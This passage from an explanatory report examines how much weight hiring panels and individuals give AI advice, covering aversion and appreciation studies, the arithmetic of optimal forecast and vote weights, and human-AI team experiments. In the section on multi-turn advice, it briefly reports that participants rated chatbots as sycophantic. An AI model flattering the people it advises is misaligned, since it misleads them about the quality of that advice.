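The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster, sometimes themselves, and the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues measured how far people adjusted their own estimates when the advice came from an algorithm, compared with when it came from another person. The HR manager could fit both findings if she took the AI's score more seriously than a stranger's but still refused to let the AI choose alone after two candidates it scored highly turned out to be poor hires.

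Researchers add to the confusion by defining algorithm aversion differently. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option available, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm, whatever its quality. A panel that rejects an unproven AI is averse to it under the wider definition, but may just be prudent under the narrower one.

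Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the findings in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable than people at the task and also see no need to treat the case individually. MIT Sloan gives predicting sales as an example. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise.

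The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* shows that people preferred humans even when AI seemed capable, if the case seemed to need personal treatment. The preference was 0.43 standard deviations in an analysis that excluded eight outlying results. Hiring may well be such a case, since many people think an AI can compare work histories efficiently but still feel that an applicant deserves to be considered by a person.

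The framework predicts averages much better than single cases. Even where both conditions held, the 80% prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies would find mild aversion. Independent coders rated how capable the AI seemed in each context, but the participants' views may have differed. Every article in the analysis dates from 2022 or earlier. People who now use AI daily may rate its capability quite differently, which on this theory would change their preference too.

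Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, and the gap can be wide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Average donations were similar in all three groups. Because neither kind of advice had a detectable effect on the average, the experiment provides little evidence about their relative weight. Donations also depend on personal values, and people may treat advice about them differently from advice about a fact.

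### Difficulty, expertise and stakes

People rely more on algorithms when they find a task hard. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that as difficulty increased, people relied more on an algorithm than on other people's answers. This seems sensible unless the task is just as hard for the algorithm.

Expertise can make people more sceptical of AI advice. In *Do as AI say*, physicians rated the quality of diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists, the experts in the task, rated it lower when the label named an AI, while doctors in internal and emergency medicine showed no significant difference. The radiologists were also much better at marking down inaccurate advice, so experts' scepticism may combine an unfair bias against AI with a real ability to spot its mistakes. The ratings do not measure how much weight either group gave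 the advice when making a diagnosis.

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* found that people rejected a superior algorithm more often when the consequences were serious, which is when rejecting it does the most harm. The marketing researcher Ana Valenzuela, who co-authored the meta-analysis that found attitudes improving, describes a similar pattern across fields in Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*. Reactions were most negative in areas such as transport, law and social welfare, and least negative in business operations and management. Comparisons across fields are weaker evidence about the effect of stakes, because law and operations differ in many other ways.

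People also judge the company behind the AI. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes a retirement investment task in which people's use of AI advice depended on how trustworthy and expert they considered the firm providing it. A hiring panel might discount a good system because it dislikes the vendor.

### Why people give too little or too much

Whether a weight is too low or too high depends on how accurate the AI and the person are. Researchers have offered several explanations for why people choose the wrong weight, some with much stronger experimental support than others.

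People stay close to their first judgement in nearly all the advice experiments, but the reasons are mostly inferred. The HR manager may stay near 60 because she overrates her own judgement, or because she remembers her reasons for 60 and has none for the AI's 90. She may also stop adjusting once she reaches a number that seems plausible. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their conference paper that they did not measure the psychological factors behind people's choices, such as how confident people were in their first ratings.

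*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) reports a hiring experiment that manipulated something close to confidence. Managers preferred to choose between workers themselves rather than delegate to an algorithm, and workers also chose a human manager more often than the algorithm. Feedback on how well they had picked the best workers made managers more willing to delegate, because on average they had overrated themselves. At least part of their reluctance therefore came from a mistaken view of their own skill, which a company could correct by tracking how well they choose and telling them the results.

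There is weaker evidence that people hold back because they cannot see the AI's reasons. In the same hiring experiment, details of how the algorithm worked did not make managers or workers more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared a model that showed its decision logic with one that did not, and found no significant effect on people's willingness to rely on it. The credit-rating researchers advise companies to make an AI's reasoning visible, but their summary does not describe an experiment that tested the effect of doing so. A panel should not count on explanations to greatly increase the AI's weight, but there are other good reasons to show why a candidate scored 90, such as letting the panel check for errors.

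The evidence for the effect of control is stronger. In a second paper, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* replicated the effect. Both experiments varied whether people could adjust the forecasts, so the causal claim is sound, but they don't show whether people value control for its own sake or expect their adjustments to improve the forecast. A panel that resists giving an AI a fixed 30% weight might accept that weight if its members could move the total by up to 3 points.

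Fear of blame could lead people to give an AI either more weight or less. The department head might follow the AI so that she can point to it if the hire fails, or reject it because she would be embarrassed to say that a computer had made the choice. Forecasting experiments suggest that managers take advice to reduce their personal responsibility as well as their errors. In most of the studies described above, though, nobody had to answer to a boss, so it is only conjecture that blame explains their results.

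Apparent aversion to algorithms may also come from a lack of feedback. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, whose research appears in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, argue that the setting in which people supervise a machine can prevent them from learning whether it decides better than they do. For example, a hiring panel that overrules the AI and rejects a candidate will never see how she would have performed. Even if the AI's decisions were better, the panel could keep overruling it for years without any dislike of algorithms, and its records would not show the mistakes.

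Researchers have studied less directly whether people give an AI too much weight. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior managers a vignette about a research and development investment, and concluded that AI-based advice changes managers' choices and distorts how they see the outcome. The investment in the vignette had no known result, so the experiment can show that an AI label sways managers but not that following the advice was a mistake.

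More worryingly, a small change in procedure made people more willing to delegate decisions to an AI that was no more accurate. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 192 participants pictures labelled by a simulated AI and asked how likely they would be to delegate such decisions to it. Those who first had to agree or disagree with the AI's label were more willing to delegate than those who only acknowledged it. The AI was right just 48% of the time in both groups, and participants were not told this.

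## How much weight an AI should have

The most direct answer is that an AI should have whatever weight makes the team's decisions most accurate. If some candidates would do the job better than others, and the panel wants to pick them and can find out how accurate the people and the AI are and how much their mistakes overlap, then one weight produces the smallest expected error. The panel should use that weight, whether it is 5% or 95%. On this view, managers' preference for a 70/30 split shows what they will accept but doesn't affect what the weight should be.

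The mathematics is decades old and fairly simple. Most of the disagreement is about the premises.

### The best weight in an average

Suppose the panel's scores are predictions of the rating, from 0 to 100, that each candidate would earn after a year in the job. Suppose also that the people's average and the AI's score are both unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on the whole. The best weight then depends on the standard deviation of the errors in the people's average (*h*), the standard deviation of the AI's errors (*a*), and the correlation between the two sets of errors (*r*). If the AI has weight *w*, the variance of the combined error is

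*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rha*

The minimum lies where the slope of this expression is zero:

Best AI weight = (*h*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*)

Bates and Granger introduced the method in 1969 in a paper on two sets of airline passenger forecasts, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give the full derivation and add that the best combination is always at least as accurate as the better of the two forecasts.

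Suppose the people typically miss by 10 points and the AI by 5. If their errors are unrelated, the AI's best weight is 100/125, or 80%. The combined error is then 4.5 points, slightly less than the AI's own 5, because some of the errors cancel out. At a weight of 30%, the error is 7.2 points, so the panel would do better to use the AI's scores alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AI's best weight is 75/75, or 100%, and including the people's scores doesn't reduce the error.

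| AI's weight | Combined error if *r* = 0 | Combined error if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In general, the less accurate party should get some weight only if *r*, the correlation between the two parties' errors, is smaller than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which here is 5/10. Giving the AI a 30% weight would be right if the errors were unrelated and the AI's typical error were about one and a half times the people's.

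When several people make a decision together, the formula uses the error of their average estimate, which is usually smaller than any one person's error. If three colleagues each miss by 10 points, independently, their average misses by 5.8 points, and the AI's best weight falls from 80% to 57%. A panel therefore has reason to give an AI less weight than a lone manager would.

### The best weight in a vote

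For yes-or-no votes the rule uses each voter's odds of being right. If a voter is right with probability *p*, and voters err independently, the best weight is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman date a proof by Shapley to 1979.

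An AI that judges 90% of candidates correctly gets a weight of 2.20, and a person who judges 70% correctly gets 0.85. On the three-person panel, the AI's vote should stand unless all three people oppose it, because three people have a combined weight of 2.54 and two have only 1.69.

This rule gets 91% of candidates right. The AI alone gets 90%, a majority of the three people gets 78%, and a vote that weights all four equally, with ties broken by a coin toss, gets 85%. Adding the people's votes to the AI's therefore raises accuracy by one percentage point with the right weights, but lowers it by five points with equal weights.

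Exact weights matter much less in a vote than in an average. The rule gives the AI about 46% of the total weight, but any share between 25% and 50% produces the same winners, as the earlier table of voting power shows. A panel that gives its AI 30% is therefore already using the best rule for these accuracies if it votes, but may be far from the best rule if it averages scores.

The rule also assumes that half the candidates are suitable. On that assumption, the panel should hire the divisive candidate, because the AI and the future colleague voted for her with a combined weight of 3.04 against 1.69. If only one applicant in five is suitable, and each voter is equally good at recognising suitable and unsuitable ones, a yes needs a lead of ln 4, or 1.39. Her lead is 1.35, so the panel should reject her. Shapley and Grofman require a larger majority in such cases but don't change the individual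 weights.

A panel might also raise the bar because a bad hire does more harm than a missed good one. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In the mathematical model from *Human and Machine* (2023), accurate but incomplete machine input always makes a person more accurate overall, but it can increase certain errors, such as false positives.

### When neither party is better

Many managerial decisions have no clear favourite like the AI in these examples. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, argue that combining judgements can help even then. "Ensemble" is their word for aggregation. For an average, the arithmetic is:

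Squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose a candidate would earn a rating of 70, the people predict 60 and the AI predicts 84. Their squared errors are 100 and 196, which average 148. The mean prediction is 72, and each estimate is 12 points from it, so the diversity is 144. Subtracting 144 from 148 gives the squared error of the mean prediction, which is 4, or a miss of two points. Whenever the estimates differ, the squared error of their mean is smaller than their average squared error, but the mean can still be worse than the best estimate. If the people had predicted 71, for example, the mean would have been 77.5, much further from 70 than their own estimate.

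Choudhary and colleagues expect an ensemble of people and AI to be the best choice when both do better than chance and each contributes something different. In their example of recruitment, both people and AI can read a CV, but people may also draw on interview impressions that nobody has turned into data. Choudhary and colleagues argue that without such private information, people could not be sure of adding anything, since in theory some neural network can match any predictor that uses the same data.

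This is a theory about what should work, and it leaves out generative AI. The boundary it relies on has also moved, because an AI can now read an interview transcript. The panel may have less private information than its members think.

### Whether combinations beat the better party

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

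The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

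A human made the final decision in over 95% of these systems, so the losses are evidence about how people use advice. They don't show how a fixed weight of 80% would have performed.

Newer AI has not removed the loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments on generative AI. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI divided the task, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that the division was the cause. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it covers older systems than a company would buy today.

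Two studies of medical diagnosis suggest that how human and AI judgments are combined matters a good deal. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The difference was not significant, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group.

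In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined separate diagnoses from physicians and five language models on 2,133 cases, without giving anyone the final say. They weighted each source by its accuracy on other cases and added up the results. Adding physicians improved the accuracy of each model alone and of all five combined, although most of the models were better than the average physician. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician still listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. These results are consistent with the advantage of voting over advice in *Beyond AI advice*, though the two studies can only be compared loosely because they used different cases and scoring.

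Adding people to stronger AI systems has often brought little or no gain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and people recruited online on questions that included science, long documents and detecting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time. Using the confidence of each to choose between their answers raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

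*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, covers the task closest to hiring. Managers, investors and language models predicted which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while the correlations for human evaluators ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. No team of people and AI beat the best model.

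However, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also did better with the AI than without it on questions that it could not solve, so they were doing more than copying its answers. A company that must keep a person in charge may care only whether AI helps that person. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that law students checking debt cases with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students without one.

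The formula for averages predicts that people will contribute less as AI improves. If the AI's typical error falls from 5 points to 2 while the people's stays at 10, the AI's best weight rises to 96% even when their errors are unrelated. Including the people then reduces the typical error only from 2.00 to 1.96 points. They help only if the correlation between their errors and the AI's is below 0.2.

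### When nobody knows how accurate the AI is

An accuracy of 90% is measured on a set of past cases, and a candidate who spent ten years running a family farm may resemble few of them. The panel also has little data of its own, and none on how the people it rejected would have performed. With a dozen past hires, its estimates of *h*, *a* and *r* could be so poor that the weight calculated from them is worse than a guess.

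*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews over 50 years of research in which simple averages of forecasts often beat weighted averages that should in theory be better. One reason is that a simple average doesn't require estimating the weights.

A defender of setting weights by accuracy can reply that a rough estimate is enough. In the example with unrelated errors, any AI weight from 70% to 90% keeps the combined error at or below about 4.6 points, compared with 4.5 at best. Equal weights are also a sensible default when the parties are about equally good. If their errors are unrelated, equal weights give a smaller error than the better party alone as long as the worse party's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better's. In the example, the worse party's error is twice as large, so equal weights do worse than the AI alone. A panel that doesn't know whether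 its own ratio is above or below 1.7 would benefit more from better records than from a formula.

Ideally, people would get more weight on the candidates the AI misjudges. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) estimates the possible gain on 3,957 test items. The AI was right on 65.3%, and groups of people were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. None of the methods tested captured this gain consistently. One reason, found by Xu and colleagues, is that their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

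People may learn to recognise an AI's weak spots if they find out the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants such feedback. When people had both feedback and the AI's explanations, humans and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, although the uncertainty range included zero. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the difference in results.

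### When the people and the AI share mistakes

The voting rule assumes that voters err independently, but colleagues who sat through the same interview probably don't. Suppose three people who are each right 70% of the time unanimously oppose an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the three err independently, they are right in 59% of such cases. If they always vote alike, their three votes are no more informative than one, and they are right in only 21%. The team should therefore override the AI in the first case but follow it in the second.

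The people and the AI can also make the same errors. An AI trained on the panel's past choices may have learned to overrate confident talkers because the panel did. People who work with an AI for a long time may begin to score as it does, as the students in the credit-rating studies did.

These overlaps change which weights are best, but the argument for weighting still holds. The averaging formula already includes the correlation. For votes, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose judgements are related, finding the best rule within each group, and then weighting each group as a single voter. Both methods require the panel to record every score before anyone sees another score, because otherwise it cannot measure the overlap.

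Overlap in errors also affects who should be on the panel. Suppose the AI's typical error is 5 points and the panel can add one of two people. The first has a typical error of 7 points, and her errors correlate with the AI's at 0.7. The second has a typical error of 10 points, but her errors are uncorrelated with the AI's. With the best weights, adding the first person leaves the combined error at 5.0, while adding the second reduces it to 4.5. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about teams of AI forecasters. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from it that a company replacing a panel member with an AI should replace the person whose errors add the least variety, who may not be the least accurate.

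### When people know something the AI does not

A fixed weight works badly when a rare but decisive fact comes up. Suppose the HR manager learns from a former employer that a candidate falsified safety records. All three people cut their scores by 40 points, but if the AI has 80% of the weight, the candidate's total falls by only 8. The formula uses 80% because that weight was best across all candidates, and it doesn't adjust the weight for this one.

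The panel can give the AI the fact and ask for a new score. If privacy or the law prevents that, the panel can agree in advance on facts that disqualify a candidate whatever the total. Both are better than reducing the AI's weight for everyone, which would make hundreds of ordinary decisions worse to improve a few unusual ones.

Letting the panel depart from the score for any reason is riskier. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human discretion tended to lower performance where the AI was more accurate than the humans. Still, people who feel they know something extra are sometimes right, as the physicians were about many diagnoses that the models missed. The panel can test its hunches by writing down each private fact, and the change in score it prompted, before the outcome is known.

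### When accuracy is not the point

An AI can predict a new hire's first-year sales or how long they will stay, but somebody has to decide which of these makes a good hire. If the department head wants a star and the HR manager wants someone who will train others, neither is making an error that changing the AI's weight could reduce. The formulas for setting that weight apply only after the panel has agreed on what to predict.

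Shapley and Grofman apply the idea of accuracy even here, by treating as correct whatever a majority of a very large population of voters would choose. This definition suits a committee that acts on behalf of many others. It could also justify giving a vote to an AI that predicts public opinion well, but many people would object however good its predictions were. Members of a cooperative, for example, can vote for its manager because the cooperative is theirs, regardless of how well they forecast.

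The best reply is to divide the decision so that people choose the goals and settle the trade-offs, and the AI's weight applies only to the predictions. The three colleagues on the hiring panel might decide that reliability counts twice as much as sales ability, then give most of the weight to an accurate AI's estimates of both. The split is rarely perfect, since a panel may adjust its goals after seeing which candidate ranks first.

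If the standing of the decision-makers matters for the prediction too, a team can reasonably give the AI less than its most accurate weight, but it can still calculate how much accuracy it loses. Suppose the human prediction has a typical error of 10 points, the AI's has one of 5, and the errors are unrelated. The best weight for the AI is then 80%. Giving it 30% instead raises the typical error of the combined prediction from 4.5 points to 7.2, and some of the applicants rejected as a result would have been the better hires.

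## What groups do with an AI's advice

The formulas for the best weight require each person's score from before any discussion. In many hiring panels, however, someone reads out the AI's score at the meeting, and the panel decides the final scores through discussion. An AI assigned a 30% weight may then have far more influence than that, or almost none.

### Why a group may differ from its members

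Suppose all three panel members have read that a candidate speaks four languages, but only the department head has heard from a referee that the candidate often missed deadlines. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the languages come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) and the deadlines only 40%. Psychologists use the term shared information bias for this tendency to dwell on what everyone already knows. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) describe two related habits in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* Teams often compare preferences and look for a majority when they should be exchanging facts. People also give more credit to a fact that someone else can confirm (social validation). Nobody else on the panel can confirm what the department head heard about the deadlines. An AI's facts may get even less credit if they come from a database that nobody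 on the panel has seen.

Conformity can lead a group to accept an AI's advice or to reject it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) recounts Solomon Asch's classic experiment, in which people went along with a unanimous and plainly wrong group in 37% of trials. Some people conform because they take agreement as evidence, and others because they don't want to stand out. If two panel members accept the AI's score of 90, the third may follow for either reason. If the two reject it, she may reject it too, even though she would have accepted it if she were deciding alone.

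Agreement also makes people more confident. Three managers who all doubt the AI's advice should be surer of their doubts than one manager alone. This should lower the AI's influence when group members share doubts about its advice and raise it when they agree with the advice. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether groups follow an AI more than individuals do.

### A hiring task that needs everyone's facts

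Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to test how well teams share information. In these tasks, each member has some facts that the others lack, and the team can identify the best option only by pooling them. Zercher and colleagues gave one such task to 215 students in 81 teams. Each team acted as an airline's selection committee and chose a long-haul pilot from four candidates.

There were ten facts about each candidate. Gamma had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Every member received the same 16 of the 40 facts, plus eight that no other member had. This split made the wrong candidates look better to each person alone:

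| Facts available | Gamma | Each other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One member's | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| Two members', pooled | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| All three members', pooled | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Members had ten minutes to memorise their facts, privately named a favourite candidate, and then talked face to face for up to half an hour. They knew that each member had some facts the others lacked and that one candidate was best. A correct choice earned each member €3 on top of a €12 fee.

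Two thirds of the teams also had a chatbot called Alex on a laptop. The researchers built it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind those of late 2026, and introduced it as part of the team. In one condition, Alex had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In another, it replaced the third member and had only that member's 24 facts, which led it to recommend one of the weaker candidates. Nobody told the teams how many of the facts Alex had.

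| Team | Alex's facts | Unshared facts the team mentioned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | no AI | 39% | 28.0% (7 of 25) |
| Three people and Alex | all 40 | 79% | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Two people and Alex | 24 of 40 | 58% | 28.6% (8 of 28) |

Teams without an AI did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Most of them picked a candidate whom at least two members had favoured before the discussion. These early preferences mattered much less when Alex had all the facts. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to list all the facts it had, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. However, teams chose whether to ask, so those that did may simply have been more thorough.

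It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the AI itself. Alex gave these teams a complete list of the facts, which no member had, and it had hidden instructions to compare good points with bad ones and weigh them all equally. A printed sheet with the same 40 facts might have helped just as much, but no team received one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that teams benefit from having all the facts in one place than that an AI has good judgement.

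Teams whose Alex had partial knowledge discussed its unique facts more than each other's, asked it to repeat itself more often and questioned its answers more. They followed its recommendation in only 41% of cases, compared with 79% for the fully informed version. The recommendation was wrong, so rejecting it was right, but these teams still needed to use Alex's facts. Most of them instead chose a candidate whom one of the two people had liked from the start. All eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who already preferred it.

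Zercher and colleagues explain this by social validation. Neither person could confirm the eight facts that only Alex had, so they came to doubt its other information and also rated Alex as less trustworthy. The videos fit this explanation, because teams seemed more surprised by a new fact from Alex than by one from a colleague.

Doubts about Alex can't be the whole explanation, however. The first table shows that two people who pooled all their own facts would have seen Gamma ahead without Alex's help. The pairs must also have failed to make full use of those facts, much as the all-human teams did. The two versions of Alex differed in their recommendations as well as their facts, and they worked with teams of different sizes, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

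An AI that has read the applications but not the interview notes is much like the partly informed Alex. A hiring panel can at least find out which files its AI has read. Zercher and colleagues also advise teams to check an AI's facts against original sources when no colleague can confirm them.

### The same advice for groups and individuals

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of groups and individuals. The researchers recruited people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw each defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 92 groups of up to three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

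Groups gave the same answer as COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect, because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the profiles from which the researchers drew the cases. Agreeing with such a tool 10 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, would raise a group's accuracy by only 1.3 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same increase in agreement would add 8 points. Many tools today are far more accurate than COMPAS was on these cases.

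Judging by the chat logs, the AI gained influence in two ways. Some members used its prediction as a starting point for their own. Others used it as a tiebreaker when the group could not agree, so the AI decided the cases that people found hardest to settle. Groups that overruled a wrong prediction were also more confident in their answer than individuals who did the same.

Some of the extra agreement with COMPAS could come from the effect of taking a majority, without any change in what people think. If three people would each side with the AI on 65% of cases, independently of one another, a majority of them would side with it on 72%. The experiment cannot rule this out, because participants did not record their own predictions on the test cases before seeing the AI's. Assignment to conditions was also not fully random, because anyone who waited more than five minutes for partners went on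 to work alone.

Chiang and colleagues also looked at groups whose members differed in how a defendant's race and the severity of the charge affected their predictions. These groups relied less on the AI but were no more accurate. Recruiting people with different outlooks may therefore make a panel more willing to overrule its AI without making it better at choosing when to do so.

### An AI that argues against the AI

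A devil's advocate argues against the favoured position in order to test it. People often play the part badly because they don't believe their own arguments or worry about annoying their colleagues. Because a language model has no such worries, the same laboratory used one as devil's advocate in its next experiment, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

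This time 350 people worked in 120 groups. They made a private prediction about each defendant, saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and then voted. Some groups had no chatbot. In the others, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued either against RiskComp or against the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive version checked each message and replied only when someone argued for the position it opposed.

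Only one of the four versions, the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp, significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). This is weak evidence because the interval barely excludes zero and the experiment tested four versions, and a repeat might well find no effect.

The researchers had trained RiskComp without Black defendants who had relatively few prior offences, and it was right on only 37.5% of such cases in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. The advocate helped mainly with the others, but a hiring panel would most need a sceptic when a candidate is unlike anyone in the AI's training data.

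People who worked with this advocate gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and teamwork, although their groups were the most accurate. A panel that judged the method by how its meetings felt would probably abandon it.

### Quiz teams with two AIs

Quiz competitions have clear right answers and highly motivated players. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised 24 matches in which nine teams, totalling 23 experienced players, chose two AI teammates at a time from a pool of 16. On bonus questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before deciding on a final one.

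The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AIs, which would require hindsight, would have been right 77.6% of the time. These teams did better than either the people or the AIs alone, unlike most combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis. The organisers had asked for questions that would let people and AIs make up for each other's weaknesses, so everyday work may offer smaller gains.

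The teams' error rates look tiny, but each is a share of a different set of cases:

| Error | Share of which cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance: keeping a wrong answer | first answer wrong, at least one AI had the right one | 3.9% of 998 |
| The same, when one AI repeated the team's mistake | as above, with the other AI right | 64.5% of 31 |
| Over-reliance: giving up a right answer for an AI's wrong one | first answer right | 1.7% of 666 |
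| The same, when neither AI supported the team | first answer right, no AI agreed with it | 12.9% of 62 |

Under-reliance was rare overall because a team that starts out wrong usually has little reason to keep its answer once two AIs contradict it. About 20 of the 39 missed opportunities came from the 31 cases in which one AI supported the team's wrong answer. Over-reliance was also rare because at least one AI supported the team's right answer in 604 of the 666 cases, so the team had little reason to abandon it. All these counts are best treated as approximate, since the case totals of 998 and 666 add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study.

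When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When the AIs disagreed, the figure fell to 45%, even when one of them was right. Teams that started out wrong missed a right answer in only 0.7% of 417 cases when the AIs agreed, so the 18% of cases without a switch were not all failures. The 82% must be a share of a wider set, perhaps including teams that had no need to switch.

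Gor and colleagues also write that over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but their detailed breakdown shows none in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed. All the errors were among the 245 cases where they differed. The figure above 10% may be the 12.9% for teams whose right answer neither AI supported. Two AIs that share a mistake could still mislead a team, but this breakdown is not good evidence of how often this happens.

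When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which a team picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Teams that chose an answer based on the AIs' stated confidence were right only about half the time. But over the rounds, players had also built up a record of which AI had been right about what.

In the buzzer rounds, an AI could answer for the whole team without asking anyone, and the people could only decide whether to mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. They muted at the best moment in just 9% of cases and usually muted too late, after the AI had already lost them points.

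### One, three or five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of AIs directly. Their participants worked alone, so the experiment shows how several AIs affect one person, which is only part of what happens in a panel. In the first of two studies, 260 people each judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want a second meeting. Each AI was right on 70% of the cases.

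People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. People generally did not switch to the AIs' answer more often as the number of AIs grew.

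Agreement among the AIs mattered much more than their number. In the income task, people who had started out wrong adopted a correct majority answer 90% of the time when all three AIs agreed, but only 46% of the time when one dissented. Dissent helped when the majority was wrong. People who had started out right kept their answer 60% of the time when one AI dissented, compared with 21% when all three were wrong. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. With five AIs, one dissenter did no harm and advice still improved accuracy, but a three-to-two split left people no more accurate than before.

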